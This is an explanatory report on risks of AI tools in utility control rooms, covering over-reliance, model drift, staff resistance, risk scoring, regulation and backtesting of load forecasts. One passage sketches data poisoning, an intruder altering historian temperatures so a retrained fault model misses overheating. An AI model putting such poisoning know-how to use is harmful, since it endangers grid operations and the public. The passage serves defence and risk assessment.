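# Operational Risks of AI in Utility Control Rooms: Over-Reliance, Model Drift, Data Poisoning and Staff Resistance

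## What AI tools do in a utility control room and how they can fail

A utility control room is where an electricity, gas or water company monitors and operates its network around the clock. Operators watch measurements from the field, decide what to change, and send commands to equipment that may be hundreds of kilometres away. Computers have helped them for decades. Machine-learning software is newer, and derives its rules from past data instead of having engineers write them by hand. Language models, which generate text in reply to typed questions, are newer still. Tools of both kinds now provide forecasts, alarms and recommendations in some control rooms.

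AI tools bring problems that conventional control software mostly lacks. A model's accuracy can decay even when nobody changes its code, and an attacker can corrupt the data it learns from. Operators can also trust the model too readily or refuse to use it.

### A shift in the control room

A shift in an electricity control room begins with a handover covering which lines are out for maintenance, which limits are tight and what weather is coming. For the next eight or twelve hours, the operator keeps power flows and voltages within limits, directs switching so that field crews can work on dead equipment, takes calls from power stations and neighbouring control rooms, and restores supply when something trips. The United States has about 140 primary and backup control centres for its high-voltage transmission network alone, and they process data from hundreds of thousands of substations every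 few seconds, according to *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations*, a National Renewable Energy Laboratory report by Choi, Jain and colleagues (2024).

Those data arrive through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), the system that collects field measurements and sends commands to equipment. Operators see more of SCADA than of any other part of the utility's operational technology (OT). In each substation, a small computer called the remote terminal unit reports whether breakers are open or closed and how much power is flowing. A database called the data historian stores the readings with their times, often for years. Operators mostly need the latest value, but training a model requires the past readings in the historian.

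Raw readings do not always agree with one another. Choi and colleagues give the example of a line whose meter shows 58 megawatts (MW) while the breakers connecting it appear to be open. A meter may be faulty, a communication link may have dropped, or the computer's map of the network may be out of date. The state estimator, a program that combines redundant measurements into one consistent picture of the network, has to reconcile them. In its usual form it looks for the set of voltages x that minimises

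J(x) = Σ (zᵢ − hᵢ(x))² / σᵢ²

Here zᵢ is a measurement, hᵢ(x) is the value that measurement would have if the voltages were x, and σᵢ is the meter's typical error. More accurate meters therefore count for more, and a reading far from its computed value is suspect. The calculation uses no machine learning. Transmission control rooms typically get an answer within 60 seconds, and the calculation succeeds in about 99.9% of cases. Contingency analysis then uses the result to work out what would overload if a given line or generator failed next.

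The operator then has to interpret this information and act on it. Choi and colleagues divide this work into eight sequential steps, which include collecting the measurement, judging whether it is abnormal and what will happen if it stays that way, finding the right procedure, agreeing on an action, issuing the instruction and checking the result. An AI tool can enter at any step, and the later it enters, the more of the operator's judgment it replaces.

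Gas and water control rooms use the same kind of SCADA system as electricity control rooms, but their operators usually have more time to respond to problems. A gas pipeline stores some gas under pressure, so operators monitoring pressures and compressor stations often have hours before a shortfall reaches customers, though a rupture requires a faster response. Water operators monitor tank levels, pumps, pressure and disinfectant, and much of their planning is about when to pump. Electricity networks have little comparable storage, so supply has to match demand from second to second. Most of the well-documented examples of AI in control rooms come from electricity.

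### What the tools do

*Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, an Idaho National Laboratory white paper (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), divides the operational uses of AI into detection, prediction, and optimisation and control. In a control room, these uses amount to roughly six jobs.

| Use | What goes in | What comes out | Who acts on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load and renewable forecasting | Past demand, weather forecasts, calendar, live output | Expected demand or generation for each coming interval | Operators and schedulers, who line up plants and reserves |
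| Equipment-fault prediction | Sensor readings, inspection images, maintenance records, weather | A ranking of equipment or areas by risk of failure | Maintenance planners, and the operator if equipment must come out of service |
| Alarm sorting | Live SCADA alarms, network layout | A shorter list, grouped by probable cause | The operator on shift |
| Anomaly detection | Streams of measurements, market data or network traffic | A flag on anything that departs from the normal pattern | Operator, engineer or security analyst |
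| Recommended network actions | State estimator results, forecasts, equipment limits | A proposed switching step, voltage setting or generation change | The operator, who accepts or rejects it |
| Language-model assistants | Procedures, logs, reports, a typed question | An answer, summary or draft report | The operator or engineer who asked |

Forecasting is the most established of these. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (ERCOT, 2025) describes two forecasting tools in use at the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which manages about 90% of the state's electric load. One predicts how much charge the grid's batteries will hold. The other predicts the demand of large flexible loads, which are mostly cryptocurrency mines. Both forecast two hours ahead in five-minute steps, and a day and a week ahead in hourly steps, with an update every hour. Seven types of model each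 make a forecast, and the tool averages them. A separate neural network adds another forecast for some extreme weather. ERCOT trains the large-load models at the start of each day (Butler, *ERCOT Forecasting Large Load Behavior in Operations*, 2025).

The finance chief of Santee Cooper, South Carolina's state-owned utility, said in September 2026 that a one-degree error in the temperature forecast can shift demand by about 100 MW, and that being caught short could cost up to $100,000 an hour in emergency power, Utility Dive (2026) reports. The utility is working with Google on an AI weather model and a custom load forecast. The savings it mentions, in the millions of dollars a year, are so far only expected. Hydro-Québec is more cautious. It runs an AI forecast alongside its old model and plans to drop the old one once staff are confident in the new one, according to the trade publication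 Verdict.

Utilities also use AI to predict faults, though maintenance planners are often the first to see the predictions. Stewart and colleagues cite as one example Pacific Gas and Electric, the Californian utility, which used outage-prediction models in March 2025 to ready crews before a storm. Consolidated Edison, which serves New York City, told Utility Dive that it uses AI to find potential equipment problems before they affect customers.

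Alarm sorting would help operators most directly. SCADA raises an alarm whenever a value crosses its threshold, so a single fault can set off many alarms. Choi and colleagues estimate that Texas transmission operators could have faced more than 100,000 alarms a day during Winter Storm Uri in 2021, or more than one a second, against about 1,000 on an average day. They based both figures on the size of the network rather than a count of alarms. Utilities have been asking vendors of control-room software to fix alarm floods for more than a decade, with little success. Choi and colleagues propose a generative model that links alarms to possible actions, but this is still a research idea. A working group of CIGRE, the international association of power-system engineers, finished a brochure on AI in network operation in mid-2024. It also lists data overload and the mental load on operators among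 the problems that AI might ease.

In August 2025, ERCOT was still developing a machine-learning tool to detect pricing anomalies in its electricity market. The tool was meant to replace hand-written rules that were so slow and error-prone that some faults could go unnoticed for over six months. Most of the anomalies that ERCOT staff investigated came from bad input data. Wildfire detection has gone further. Stewart and colleagues describe Californian utilities that combine sensors near power lines with AI models. A high-risk flag can trigger the system to cut power to a line or change its protection settings, which makes the detector part of the controls.

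Tools that recommend network actions are mostly at the trial stage. Kansal describes an ERCOT project to schedule voltage settings and reactive power, the component of power that supports voltage, 8 to 24 hours ahead. A vendor's algorithms went through a proof of concept on ERCOT data, but the method is described as advanced optimisation, so it is debatable whether it counts as AI. Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, is more clearly AI and further from use. Researchers have studied it for balancing generation, dispatching batteries and switching lines. Stewart and colleagues point out that a badly trained model could breach the grid's limits, and that training it safely in a simulator requires a good model of the grid, which utilities often lack. The US Energy Department's Genesis Mission is funding tools to support operators in real time, according to Larson's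 *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (2026). One recipient, a team led by Arizona State University, will build an AI to assess stresses on the grid and offer operators solutions, according to KJZZ's *ASU researchers to lead team that wants to build AI* (2026).

Language models have spread more slowly at the operator's desk than elsewhere in utilities. Dairyland Power Cooperative introduced a private generative AI platform, VoltWrite, in March 2025 and sells it as a service to other rural cooperatives, but the use that Stewart and colleagues report is remote site inspection by staff wearing augmented-reality glasses. *A Roadmap toward Agentic Intelligence in Power Systems* (Xie and Zhang, 2025) mentions a project closer to operations, the software company OATI's pilot of a generative AI platform with California's grid operator. ERCOT lists real-time advice from a language model only as a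 potential use. The model would go through SCADA data and suggest emergency steps, including load shedding, the deliberate disconnection of customers. ERCOT also says that such models have little power-system data to train on, lack safety guardrails and produce probabilistic answers, all of which limit their use in critical work.

It is hard to say how many utilities use these tools. The best figures come from an International Energy Agency survey of grid operators, summarised in CSIS's *AI for the Grid*. In that survey, 70% reported using AI for asset management and planning, but only 23% used it in daily operations such as load forecasting. Respondents preferred to keep the software in an advisory role. In September 2026, New York's utility regulator ordered the state's utilities to file a complete inventory of their AI uses, noting that the extent of use was unclear. Explanations for the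 slow uptake differ, though each may be right about different tools. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) blames outputs that are uneven or that nobody can audit. Advocates quoted in E&E News' *AI could make power grid more efficient — if utilities can persuade regulators* blame regulators for repeatedly rejecting projects.

### Three modes of operation

The same model can be nearly harmless or quite dangerous, depending on what the utility lets it do. A white paper from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's high-voltage grid, distinguishes three modes: decision support, co-pilot and active control.

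A tool that works out voltage settings, for example, could have any of three roles. In decision support, it displays a recommended setting, and the operator decides and acts. As a co-pilot, it works through the task with the operator, for instance by preparing the sequence of commands, which the operator then reviews and carries out. In active control, the tool changes the setting itself, with or without a person's final approval. Requiring approval does not make this decision support, because the command still comes from the tool.

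The modes differ in how much human review a wrong output gets before it affects the equipment. A bad recommendation has no effect until somebody follows it, but in active control a bad command may take effect before anyone has read it. However, the mode describes only the tool's formal authority. If an operator accepts every recommendation without reading it, a decision-support tool is, in practice, controlling the network.

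### Four risks

That habit is over-reliance, which means following a tool, or failing to check it, when available evidence shows that it is wrong. Suppose the forecast is for a mild evening, but the measured load has been climbing above it since two o'clock. An operator who still schedules reserves from the forecast is over-relying on it. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's output over contradictory information. An operator who follows a tool that is usually right, and checks it when there are signs of error, is using it properly.

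Model drift is a fall in a model's accuracy after deployment because the data, or the relationships behind them, have changed. Data centre growth in Texas is likely to cause it. Xie and Zhang report that ERCOT, the state's grid operator, was tracking 189 gigawatts of large loads in 2025, up from 56 in September 2024, and that most of that was data centres. Much of it may never be built. But a model trained to forecast demand from temperature and time of day will become less accurate as facilities connect whose consumption depends on computing work instead, even though nothing in the software has broken.

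In data poisoning, an attacker deliberately corrupts the data a model learns from so that the trained model errs in a way that suits the attacker. An intruder with access to the historian might, for example, lower the temperatures recorded in the days before past transformer failures. The next model trained on those records would not learn that overheating is a warning sign. Poisoning differs from false data injection, in which the attacker falsifies live measurements fed to an existing model or estimator. The model is still sound once the false readings stop, whereas a poisoned model stays wrong until the utility retrains it on clean data.

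Staff resistance occurs when operators or other staff are reluctant to use a tool or refuse to use it. An operator who has seen an alarm sorter rank two important alarms too low may ignore the sorted list and go back to the full one, even after engineers have fixed the fault. ERCOT says power-system experts hesitate partly because they cannot see how some models reach their results, particularly where reliability is crucial. Their hesitation is often reasonable, and resistance to a bad tool protects the network. Resistance becomes a risk when the tool is sound and staff ignore its warnings.

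These problems do the most damage in combination. Suppose a load forecast has drifted until it is 300 MW too low at the evening peak. An operator who compares it with the measured load in the early afternoon sees the gap opening and has hours to find more generation, so the error leads only to some extra expense and a few phone calls. If nobody makes the comparison, the shortage appears at the peak, when the spare plant may be too slow to start. A poisoned forecast can cause the same shortage, on an evening the attacker may have chosen. Operators may also disregard a correct forecast of a shortage if the forecasts were wrong all the previous month, quite likely from uncorrected drift.

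## Deciding what a tool may do and which rules apply

A utility should choose a tool's mode of operation before it buys or builds the tool, because that choice determines how much testing, training and security work the tool will need. In most cases, the utility can choose by asking whether a simpler method would do, what a wrong output could cause, how long the operator has to check the output, and whether anyone can undo the resulting action. Laws and regulators may then narrow the choice.

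### The four questions

Control rooms have conventional methods for most of their problems, such as a formula that relates demand to temperature, or an optimiser with explicit limits. Engineers can inspect these methods and know how they fail. If one of them is accurate enough, an AI tool adds risk for little gain. In December 2025, CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, issued guidance with seven partner agencies advising utilities to consider established methods first. In its fictional example, a company decides beforehand that a tool for predicting generator failures must give 30 days' warning, cut downtime by 25% and cut maintenance costs by 15%. Targets like these give a utility grounds to reject a tool that is impressive but doesn't meet them.

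The second question concerns the worst credible output, not the average one. Errors in both directions count, because some tools have no harmless default. The *Cognito Framework Workbook* (Jones, Stewart and colleagues, 2026), an Idaho National Laboratory guide for electric utilities, gives the example of wildfire detection. A missed fire can kill people, but a false alarm can lead the utility to cut power to people who depend on medical equipment at home.

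An operator's approval is a safeguard only if the operator has time to check the tool's output properly, using information that doesn't come from the tool. That time runs from when the output appears to the last moment the operator can start to act.

Reversing a command is often easier than reversing its effects. An operator can reopen a gas valve in moments, but if the pressure in a neighbourhood has already collapsed, pilot lights will have gone out and crews must visit each building before restoring the supply. A pump that stops too suddenly can burst a water main, which will need repair even if the operator restarts the pump immediately.

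Decision support is the sensible starting point for any tool that passes the first question. A co-pilot makes sense when preparing commands by hand is slow or error-prone and the operator still has time to review each command. Active control is defensible when each action is small and easy to offset, or when conventional software checks every command against fixed limits and blocks the unsafe ones. The Swiss transmission operator Swissgrid uses an AI tool for active control. The tool fully automatically chooses and activates control energy, the power that corrects short-term gaps between supply and demand, and operators regularly check the results. If one activation is too large, another can usually offset it.

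The hardest cases combine severe consequences with very little time to act. People often want to automate urgent decisions because a machine reacts faster than a person, but urgency also leaves no time to catch the machine's mistakes. Utilities have long handled these cases with protection relays, simple devices that disconnect faulty equipment according to fixed settings. Utilities can also work out the response the day before.

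### Two cases: a load forecast and an overload

Suppose a model forecasts at noon the next day's 6 pm peak. On the utility's own data, it has to beat the simple method of taking the most similar recent day and correcting it for temperature. Santee Cooper's figures are 100 MW per degree and up to $100,000 an hour for emergency power, so a three-degree error over a four-hour peak would leave the utility 300 MW short and could cost $400,000. In a severe cold spell, there may be no power to buy, and customers may be cut off.

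The operator has up to 30 hours to catch the error and can compare the two forecasts at once. Scheduling more plant corrects the mistake, but only while there is time to start it. If the last spare plant needs six hours to start, the real deadline is noon on the day. Decision support fits this case well. The utility can even let the AI forecast fill in the schedule by default, provided a scheduler must review it whenever it differs from the simple forecast by more than, say, 150 MW.

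Suppose a line trips and the load on a parallel line rises to 115% of that line's normal rating, which it can carry for 15 minutes. A tool proposes to relieve the overloaded line by switching two other lines to a different busbar, one of the metal conductors that join lines inside a substation. The established alternatives are to use a switching plan that engineers studied in advance, or to lower generation at one end of the overloaded line and raise it at the other.

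A wrong proposal could overload a third line and start a cascade of failures, or energise equipment that a field crew is working on. If noticing the problem takes three minutes, producing and reading the proposal two, and switching four, six minutes remain for checking. That should be enough to run contingency analysis on one proposal, but perhaps not to telephone every crew. Operators can switch the breakers back in seconds, but by then a cascade would have cut off customers. The tool should therefore stay in decision support and show only proposals that have passed contingency analysis and avoid equipment listed as under maintenance. If six minutes proves too short in drills, operators should use the prepared plan.

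*Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) describes a research prototype that produced such proposals in less than a second on a simulated grid and left the final decision to the operator. Software for real networks is slower. NESO, Britain's electricity system operator, found that existing algorithms for optimising the network's layout were too slow for planning within the day, particularly when they used full alternating-current calculations. Simplified calculations are fast enough to find ways to relieve overheated lines, but they leave out voltage problems. Operators should therefore run the full calculation on the chosen proposal before switching. Checking one layout this way takes much less time than searching through thousands.

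### GridOptions: several plans and a human choice

TenneT, the Dutch transmission operator, now makes some decisions about grid congestion a day ahead. Its GridOptions tool searches for ways to relieve expected congestion by changing how lines connect inside substations. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the first AI-based decision-support tool in a transmission operator's control room.

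The tool uses quality-diversity optimisation, which keeps a set of plans that all perform well but differ from one another, rather than searching for a single best plan. It judges each plan on how well it keeps the network within its security limits and how complicated it is to carry out. For example, one plan might remove most of an overload with five switching steps, while another removes less with one step. The operator sees evidence for and against each plan and decides. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, a thesis from Delft University of Technology, confirms that such tools still only assist operators.

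Leyli-abadi and colleagues argue that giving operators several plans to choose from reduces both over-reliance and unjustified distrust, because operators have to compare the plans instead of accepting or rejecting a single recommendation. This is plausible, but they give no measurements to support it, and one of them works for TenneT. An operator in a hurry could still pick the top plan every time.

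The results for the network are better documented. The developers' own paper, *GridOptions Tool*, reports that the tool's plans improved significantly on both doing nothing and the strategies operators already knew. According to *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025), even simple plans could reduce line congestion by 10–20%. However, the tool covered only eight substations, and its calculations took too long for same-day use.

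All of the tool's users also took part in a usability study, which combined tasks designed for the tool with standard questionnaires on usability and workload. The tool scored highly on almost every measure. This is encouraging for acceptance, but a tool can be pleasant to use and still lead people into error. TenneT would have to include bad plans in a test to learn whether operators catch them.

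### Scoring the risk with Cognito

Cognito, the Idaho framework, gives utilities a more formal way to judge consequences. The user picks an AI application from a catalogue, which rates it as low, moderate, high or highest consequence. The user then scores the utility's own version from 0 to 5 in nine categories. A total of 0–15 means low risk, 16–30 medium and 31–45 high. If the risk is medium or high, the user must analyse in more depth how the tool could fail, who may override it and what safeguards it needs.

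The table below applies the method to the two cases above. The scores are illustrative, and another assessor could reasonably choose different ones.

| Category | Day-ahead forecast | Switching recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of service | 2 | 5 |
| Outage duration | 1 | 4 |
| Safety | 1 | 5 |
| Equipment damage | 0 | 4 |
| Privacy | 0 | 0 |
| Loss of critical data | 0 | 0 |
| Economic cost | 3 | 4 |
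| Reliability statistics | 1 | 4 |
| Reputation | 2 | 4 |
| **Total** | **10 (low)** | **30 (medium)** |

The method puts the two tools in the right order, but it rates a tool that could black out a city and kill someone as only a medium risk, because it adds up the category scores. A switching tool that handles no personal data and can't destroy records can score at most 35 points, and it needs 31 to count as high risk.

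A bigger problem is that dangerous tools can score low. Consider a tool that plans switching for maintenance and could energise a line while a crew is working on it. It might score 5 for safety, 5 for reputation and 3 for cost, with no customer losing power. The total is 13, so the method rates a potentially fatal error as low risk and doesn't require the deeper analysis. Even top scores for lost service, outage duration and safety add up to only 15, which is still low.

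The catalogue has a similar inconsistency. Jones and colleagues rate AI that works out switching sequences during outages as high consequence, but rate AI that optimises them for planned work as low consequence because people review the sequence before anyone acts. The extra time for review is a fair reason to distinguish the two, but none of the nine scores covers checking time or reversibility, so a utility has to consider those separately.

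Cognito is still useful as a meeting agenda. It makes operations, security and legal staff discuss what happens if the tool is unavailable, wrong or slow, and who has the authority to switch it off. Its worked example, an anonymous utility planning maintenance outages at power plants, provides little evidence about whether the scores predict trouble in a control room. The web version, Idaho National Laboratory's *COGNITO*, describes the first phase as enough to decide whether to go ahead. A utility would be safer if it also did the full analysis whenever safety or loss of service scored 4 or 5, whatever the total.

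### The joint guidance and the vendor's contract

The December 2025 guidance is broader than Cognito and covers gas, water and other infrastructure as well as electricity. Agencies from seven countries put their names to it. It has four principles:

1. Understand AI, including its particular risks and the training that staff need.
2. Consider whether and how to use it in OT, including the business case, the data and the role of vendors.
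3. Establish governance, with clear responsibilities, testing and regular audits.
4. Build in human oversight and ways to fail safely.

CISA and ASD's ACSC advise utilities to limit AI's active control without a person in the loop, and to make sure that any process using AI can return to conventional automation or manual operation. They warn that problems in active control can escalate before operators notice them. They also say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because the models can produce plausible but false information.

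That allows the use of a language model to find the right page of a procedure. But when an operator has two minutes and the model's summary is the only thing on the screen, informing a safety decision is hard to distinguish from making one. A cautious utility would have the model display the original procedure and would not use the model at all in emergency switching.

The guidance also recognises that AI may arrive inside equipment the utility buys for other reasons. It advises utilities to negotiate several terms with vendors:

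- The vendor explains which AI features the product contains and how they work.
- It lists the product's software components, along with the source of any AI model and where it runs.
- It tells the utility if it finds signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action.
- It accepts limits on how it may use, store and transmit the utility's data, including for training.
- It says whether the product can work on the utility's premises without a constant internet connection.
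- The utility can turn specified AI features on and off itself.

The last term may be the most valuable, because it lets the utility turn off a misbehaving feature without waiting for the vendor. This only helps if the rest of the product works without it. If an alarm system can only display the AI-sorted list, operators have no other display to use when the AI is off, so the acceptance tests should include a shift without it. Jones and colleagues also advise utilities to specify in the contract who is responsible for updates. This matters particularly when the vendor hosts the model, since a new version could behave differently overnight. Small utilities may struggle to get all of these terms alone and could do better by buying jointly.

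The guidance is voluntary, and no utility can be fined for ignoring it. But if a utility writes the advice into a contract, the vendor has to comply with it.

### Rules that bind utilities

The most detailed AI-specific law is the European Union's AI Act. It classes an AI system as high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act's preamble excludes tools used only for cybersecurity and describes safety components as protecting the infrastructure itself, or people and property, with water-pressure monitoring as an example. A day-ahead load forecast would therefore usually fall outside the category. A tool that recommends switching during an overload is a borderline case, and the utility should take legal advice before assuming that human approval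 exempts it.

Article 14 of the Act requires designers of high-risk systems to make human oversight effective. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including measures against data poisoning. Utilities that use these systems must, among other things, assign trained people to oversee them and keep the logs they control for at least six months.

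These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on the EU's "digital omnibus" amendments, which move the date for this category to 2 December 2027. A utility should confirm the amended date in the EU's Official Journal, since without the amendment the duties would already apply. Systems on the market by the application date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, which gives vendors some incentive to keep old designs unchanged.

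The United States has no equivalent law for utilities. The NERC critical-infrastructure protection (CIP) standards are mandatory for the high-voltage grid, and violations can bring fines of more than $1 million a day. NERC wrote most of them before generative AI, and they apply to computer systems whether or not those systems learn. Jones and colleagues point to five standards as relevant to AI tools: those on network perimeters (CIP-005), system security (CIP-007), incident response (CIP-008), communication between control centres (CIP-012) and the supply chain (CIP-013).

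Whether these standards cover a tool depends largely on whether its failure or misuse would harm the grid's operation within 15 minutes. A server that produces tomorrow's forecast is often not covered, but one that advises operators during an overload may well be. The utility must control access to covered equipment, monitor it and manage changes to its software. These controls don't show that the model is accurate, so a forecasting tool could meet every CIP requirement and still predict load 300 MW too low. The standards also exclude most local distribution networks, as well as gas and water systems.

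Federal pipeline rules cover the operator's work more directly. Since 2009, control-room regulations for gas and hazardous-liquid pipelines have required companies to define operators' responsibilities, limit fatigue, manage alarms and train staff. Companies must also test their communication plan for manual operation every year. The rules don't mention AI, but an AI tool that hides or reorders safety alarms affects duties the company already has. Some smaller gas companies are exempt from many of these requirements. Water utilities have no comparable federal control-room rule, although those serving more than 3,300 people must assess the risks to their automated systems.

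State regulators have begun by collecting information. On 17 September 2026 New York's Public Service Commission ordered gas, water and electric utilities to list all their AI uses. Utilities must state whether each tool uses classical machine learning or generative AI, and report twice a year, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026). Utility Dive reports that they must also disclose their policies and procedures, which the commission will compare with accepted governance frameworks. The commission's definition of AI covers any machine-based system that makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" for objectives set by people, so it might well include a simple statistical forecast.

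Utilities had 60 days to file, so the first filings were due on about 16 November. National Grid had said it would provide its inventory, but press coverage of any filings seems to have been little or none by early December. Readers can check the commission's docket for them. The order requires utilities to disclose their tools but doesn't limit what those tools may do.

Arizona has taken a softer approach. The Arizona Corporation Commission's *Commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson Opens Formal Inquiry* (2026) requests, but does not require, that electricity, gas and larger water companies describe their uses of AI. It also announces plans for a workshop before the end of the year.

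The rules and guidance treat the two earlier cases quite differently:

| Source | Status | Day-ahead forecast | Switching recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law | Usually not high-risk | Possibly high-risk |
| NERC CIP standards | Mandatory for the high-voltage grid | Often outside the 15-minute definition | Probably inside it if operators depend on the tool |
| New York order | Binding in the state | Must be reported | Must be reported |
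| CISA and ASD's ACSC | Voluntary | Use a simpler method if it is good enough | Keep a person in the loop |
| Cognito | Voluntary | Moderate in the catalogue | High for outages, low for planned work |

### Whether AI needs rules of its own

Opponents of new rules can point out that utilities are already responsible for the result. A transmission operator has to keep its lines within limits whether the advice came from a model, a colleague or a printed procedure. Rules aimed at AI also have to define it, and a definition can easily cover statistical methods that have been in use for decades, as New York's shows. A utility may then keep a worse forecast to avoid the months of paperwork required for a new one.

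Some politicians want to encourage AI on the grid, and a House committee held a hearing on bills to do so on 29 April, according to E&E News. Senator Martin Heinrich, a Democrat who supports incentives, told the outlet that part of the problem at some utilities and regulators was "more cultural" than economic.

The argument for specific rules is that existing ones miss the ways models fail. Security standards cover who can enter a system, and reliability standards cover whether the network stayed within its limits, but neither covers whether a model has drifted since its last test or whether operators could tell if it had. Penalties after a blackout also come too late for the people affected. And regulators can't judge how serious the problem is without knowing which tools their utilities use, which New York's commission admitted it doesn't know.

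Both sides are partly right, because the case for binding rules depends on the tool. An inventory costs little, and a regulator probably needs one. Binding requirements for independent testing, human override and a working fallback are justified for active control and for advice that operators must follow within minutes. They would add cost but little safety for a day-ahead forecast that has a simple alternative beside it. The EU's focus on safety components and NERC's 15-minute definition both roughly match this division, though neither was designed around how long an operator has to check an output.

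## Testing a tool before operators depend on it

A tool that does well in a vendor's demonstration may still fail on the utility's own network, in its worst weather or overnight. Utilities can find most such failures early by testing in five stages, each closer to real operation than the last. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend testing in a similar order, first on equipment built for testing, then on realistic systems with real hardware attached, and only then in production. Sandia National Laboratories' *As data-center demand grows, Sandia advances AI controls to keep voltage steady* describes a voltage controller that followed this order, from computer simulation to a laboratory with real grid hardware and then to two field sites in Lubbock, Texas.

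| Stage | What it can show | What it cannot show | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past data in time order | Accuracy on days that really happened | Trouble with live data, or events that have never happened | No better than the existing method in the conditions that matter |
| Simulation | Behaviour in rare faults, record loads and changed networks | Anything the simulator leaves out | Dangerous outputs that neither software checks nor operators catch |
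| Shadow mode | Accuracy, delays and gaps on live data | What operators would do with the outputs | Outputs arrive too late, or are much less accurate than on past data |
| Limited use | Effects on real decisions and workload | Rare events that don't occur during the trial | Operators follow wrong outputs that they had the information to reject |
| Full use | Performance across all shifts, areas and seasons | How the tool will do after the network changes | Results fall below the limit set for withdrawing the tool |

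Before testing begins, the project team should agree on the reasons to stop, because it is easy to explain away a bad result after a year of work.

### Past data in time order

The cheapest test uses records the utility already has. Engineers train the model on older years and test it on later ones. They shouldn't divide the hours between training and testing at random, because the model might then train on 3 pm and 5 pm of one afternoon and be tested on 4 pm, which it could pass by averaging the other two.

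Abubakkar, Debnath and Mia (2026), in *Interpretable Physics-Informed Load Forecasting for U.S. Grid Resilience*, split eight years of hourly Texas load properly, training on 2018–2022, choosing settings on 2023 and testing on 2024–2025. A walk-forward test repeats this process many times. The model forecasts a day or two, engineers give it the actual load, and the starting point moves forward. *Reliable Grid Forecasting* (2026) used this method on California load to evaluate 113,376 hourly predictions, made up to 48 hours ahead.

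The model must also get only the information that was available at the time. Weather data makes this easy to get wrong, because utilities store the actual temperature, while the operator had only a forecast. In January 2026, PJM Interconnection, which runs the high-voltage grid in all or part of 13 US states and the District of Columbia, expected a record winter peak of 147 gigawatts on the 27th. According to PJM's *January Cold Weather Operations* (2026), the day was 6°F warmer than forecast five days earlier. Schools and government offices also closed. Schools typically announced closures between 10 pm and 5 am, long after PJM's 1 pm deadline for publishing the next day's load forecast. A test that used measured temperatures and a list of closed schools would hide both the error in the weather forecast and the late notice of closures. Engineers should instead use archived weather forecasts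 issued before the deadline.

### Scoring the bad days separately

The consultant Alison Silverstein told S&P Global (2023) that, with forecast errors, "what matters is not the mean but the misses". PJM's forecasts of the daily peak missed by an average of 1.87% in January, according to Smith and Kimmel (2026) in *System Operations Report*. On 27 January, however, the day-ahead forecast missed by 7.65%, or roughly 10,000 MW. Operators can manage a 2% error every day, but a single 8% error can use up their reserves.

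A tool can have a lower average error and still be more dangerous. Suppose an AI forecast is off by 1% on 350 ordinary days and by 8% on 15 days of extreme weather, while the existing method is off by 1.5% and 4%. The AI forecast has the lower average error over the year, 1.3% compared with 1.6%, but its errors are twice as large on the extreme-weather days, when the utility has the least spare capacity.

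The direction of the error matters too. PJM's January miss was an over-forecast, which costs money. *Winter Storm Fern*, a presentation by PJM's independent market monitor (Romero Luna, 2026), puts uplift payments at $805 million over ten days. These payments cover generators' costs when market prices don't. The forecast explains only part of the total, because PJM also started plants early over worries about gas supplies. Under-forecasts can leave a utility short of power. Several American grid operators under-forecast their peaks by 4% to 9% during Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022.

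To score conditions separately, engineers need a rule for labelling them. *Bayesian Transformer for Probabilistic Load Forecasting in Smart Grids* (2026) defines a cold snap as three or more consecutive days on which the minimum temperature is below the 5th percentile for that calendar month. Its heat-wave rule uses the 95th percentile in a similar way. Extreme periods made up 6.2–9.8% of the test hours on the five grids in the study. A utility could use labels like these:

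| Condition | Which periods to label | What to examine |
|---|---|---|
| Cold snap | Three days or more below the 5th percentile | Morning and evening peaks, with the first cold snap of the season on its own |
| Heat wave | Three days or more above the 95th percentile | The late-afternoon peak, and whether errors grow from day to day |
| Storm | The windiest 20% of days, plus ice and snow warnings | Results for each district |
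| Holiday or closure | Public holidays, the days around them, school closures | The morning peak, and holidays that coincide with extreme weather |
| Outage | Major lines or plants out of service, or measurements missing | Whether the tool's outputs are still usable |

Engineers should also mark the hours when the utility disconnected customers, because the recorded load in those hours is lower than the real demand. A model trained on it could learn that people use less electricity in a severe freeze.

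The loss of accuracy in bad conditions varies a lot. The best model that Abubakkar and colleagues built had an average error of 1.18% overall and 2.07% in 142 extreme events. The error of one of its two components rose from 1.72% to 3.48%. In the Californian study, by contrast, errors were only 3.4% larger than average when the temperature exceeded 30°C, so a 2% error would become about 2.07%. A utility can't assume that either result applies to its own tool, so it has to measure the loss itself.

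Testing should also use the same definition of "extreme event" for every model. An older model in the Texas comparison seems to do better in extreme events than overall (1.30% versus 1.41%), but the researchers had tested it under a different definition.

Some conditions occur too rarely to score a tool's performance in them. PJM said its model "had never seen" the combination of rapid cooling, a holiday and a weekend that came with Winter Storm Elliott. MISO, the grid operator to its west, searched its December records and found no day with temperatures close to those it expected. When a category contains only one or two days, testers should report the tool as untested in that condition and use simulation instead.

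### Comparing the tool with the existing method

Engineers can learn little from an AI tool's 2% forecast error until they know how the current method did in the same hours with the same information. They should compare the tool with the forecast operators actually used, including any manual corrections. Otherwise they will be testing it against a weaker method than the one it will replace.

Researchers often test their models against baselines that are too easy to beat. Abubakkar and colleagues compare their model with a linear regression whose average error is 7,390 MW. But their models forecast only one hour ahead, and in 99.5% of the training hours the load changed by less than about 4,800 MW from the previous hour. Using the last reading as the forecast would almost certainly have beaten the regression. Their model's average error of 713 MW is still good, but comparing it with the regression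 makes it look better than it is.

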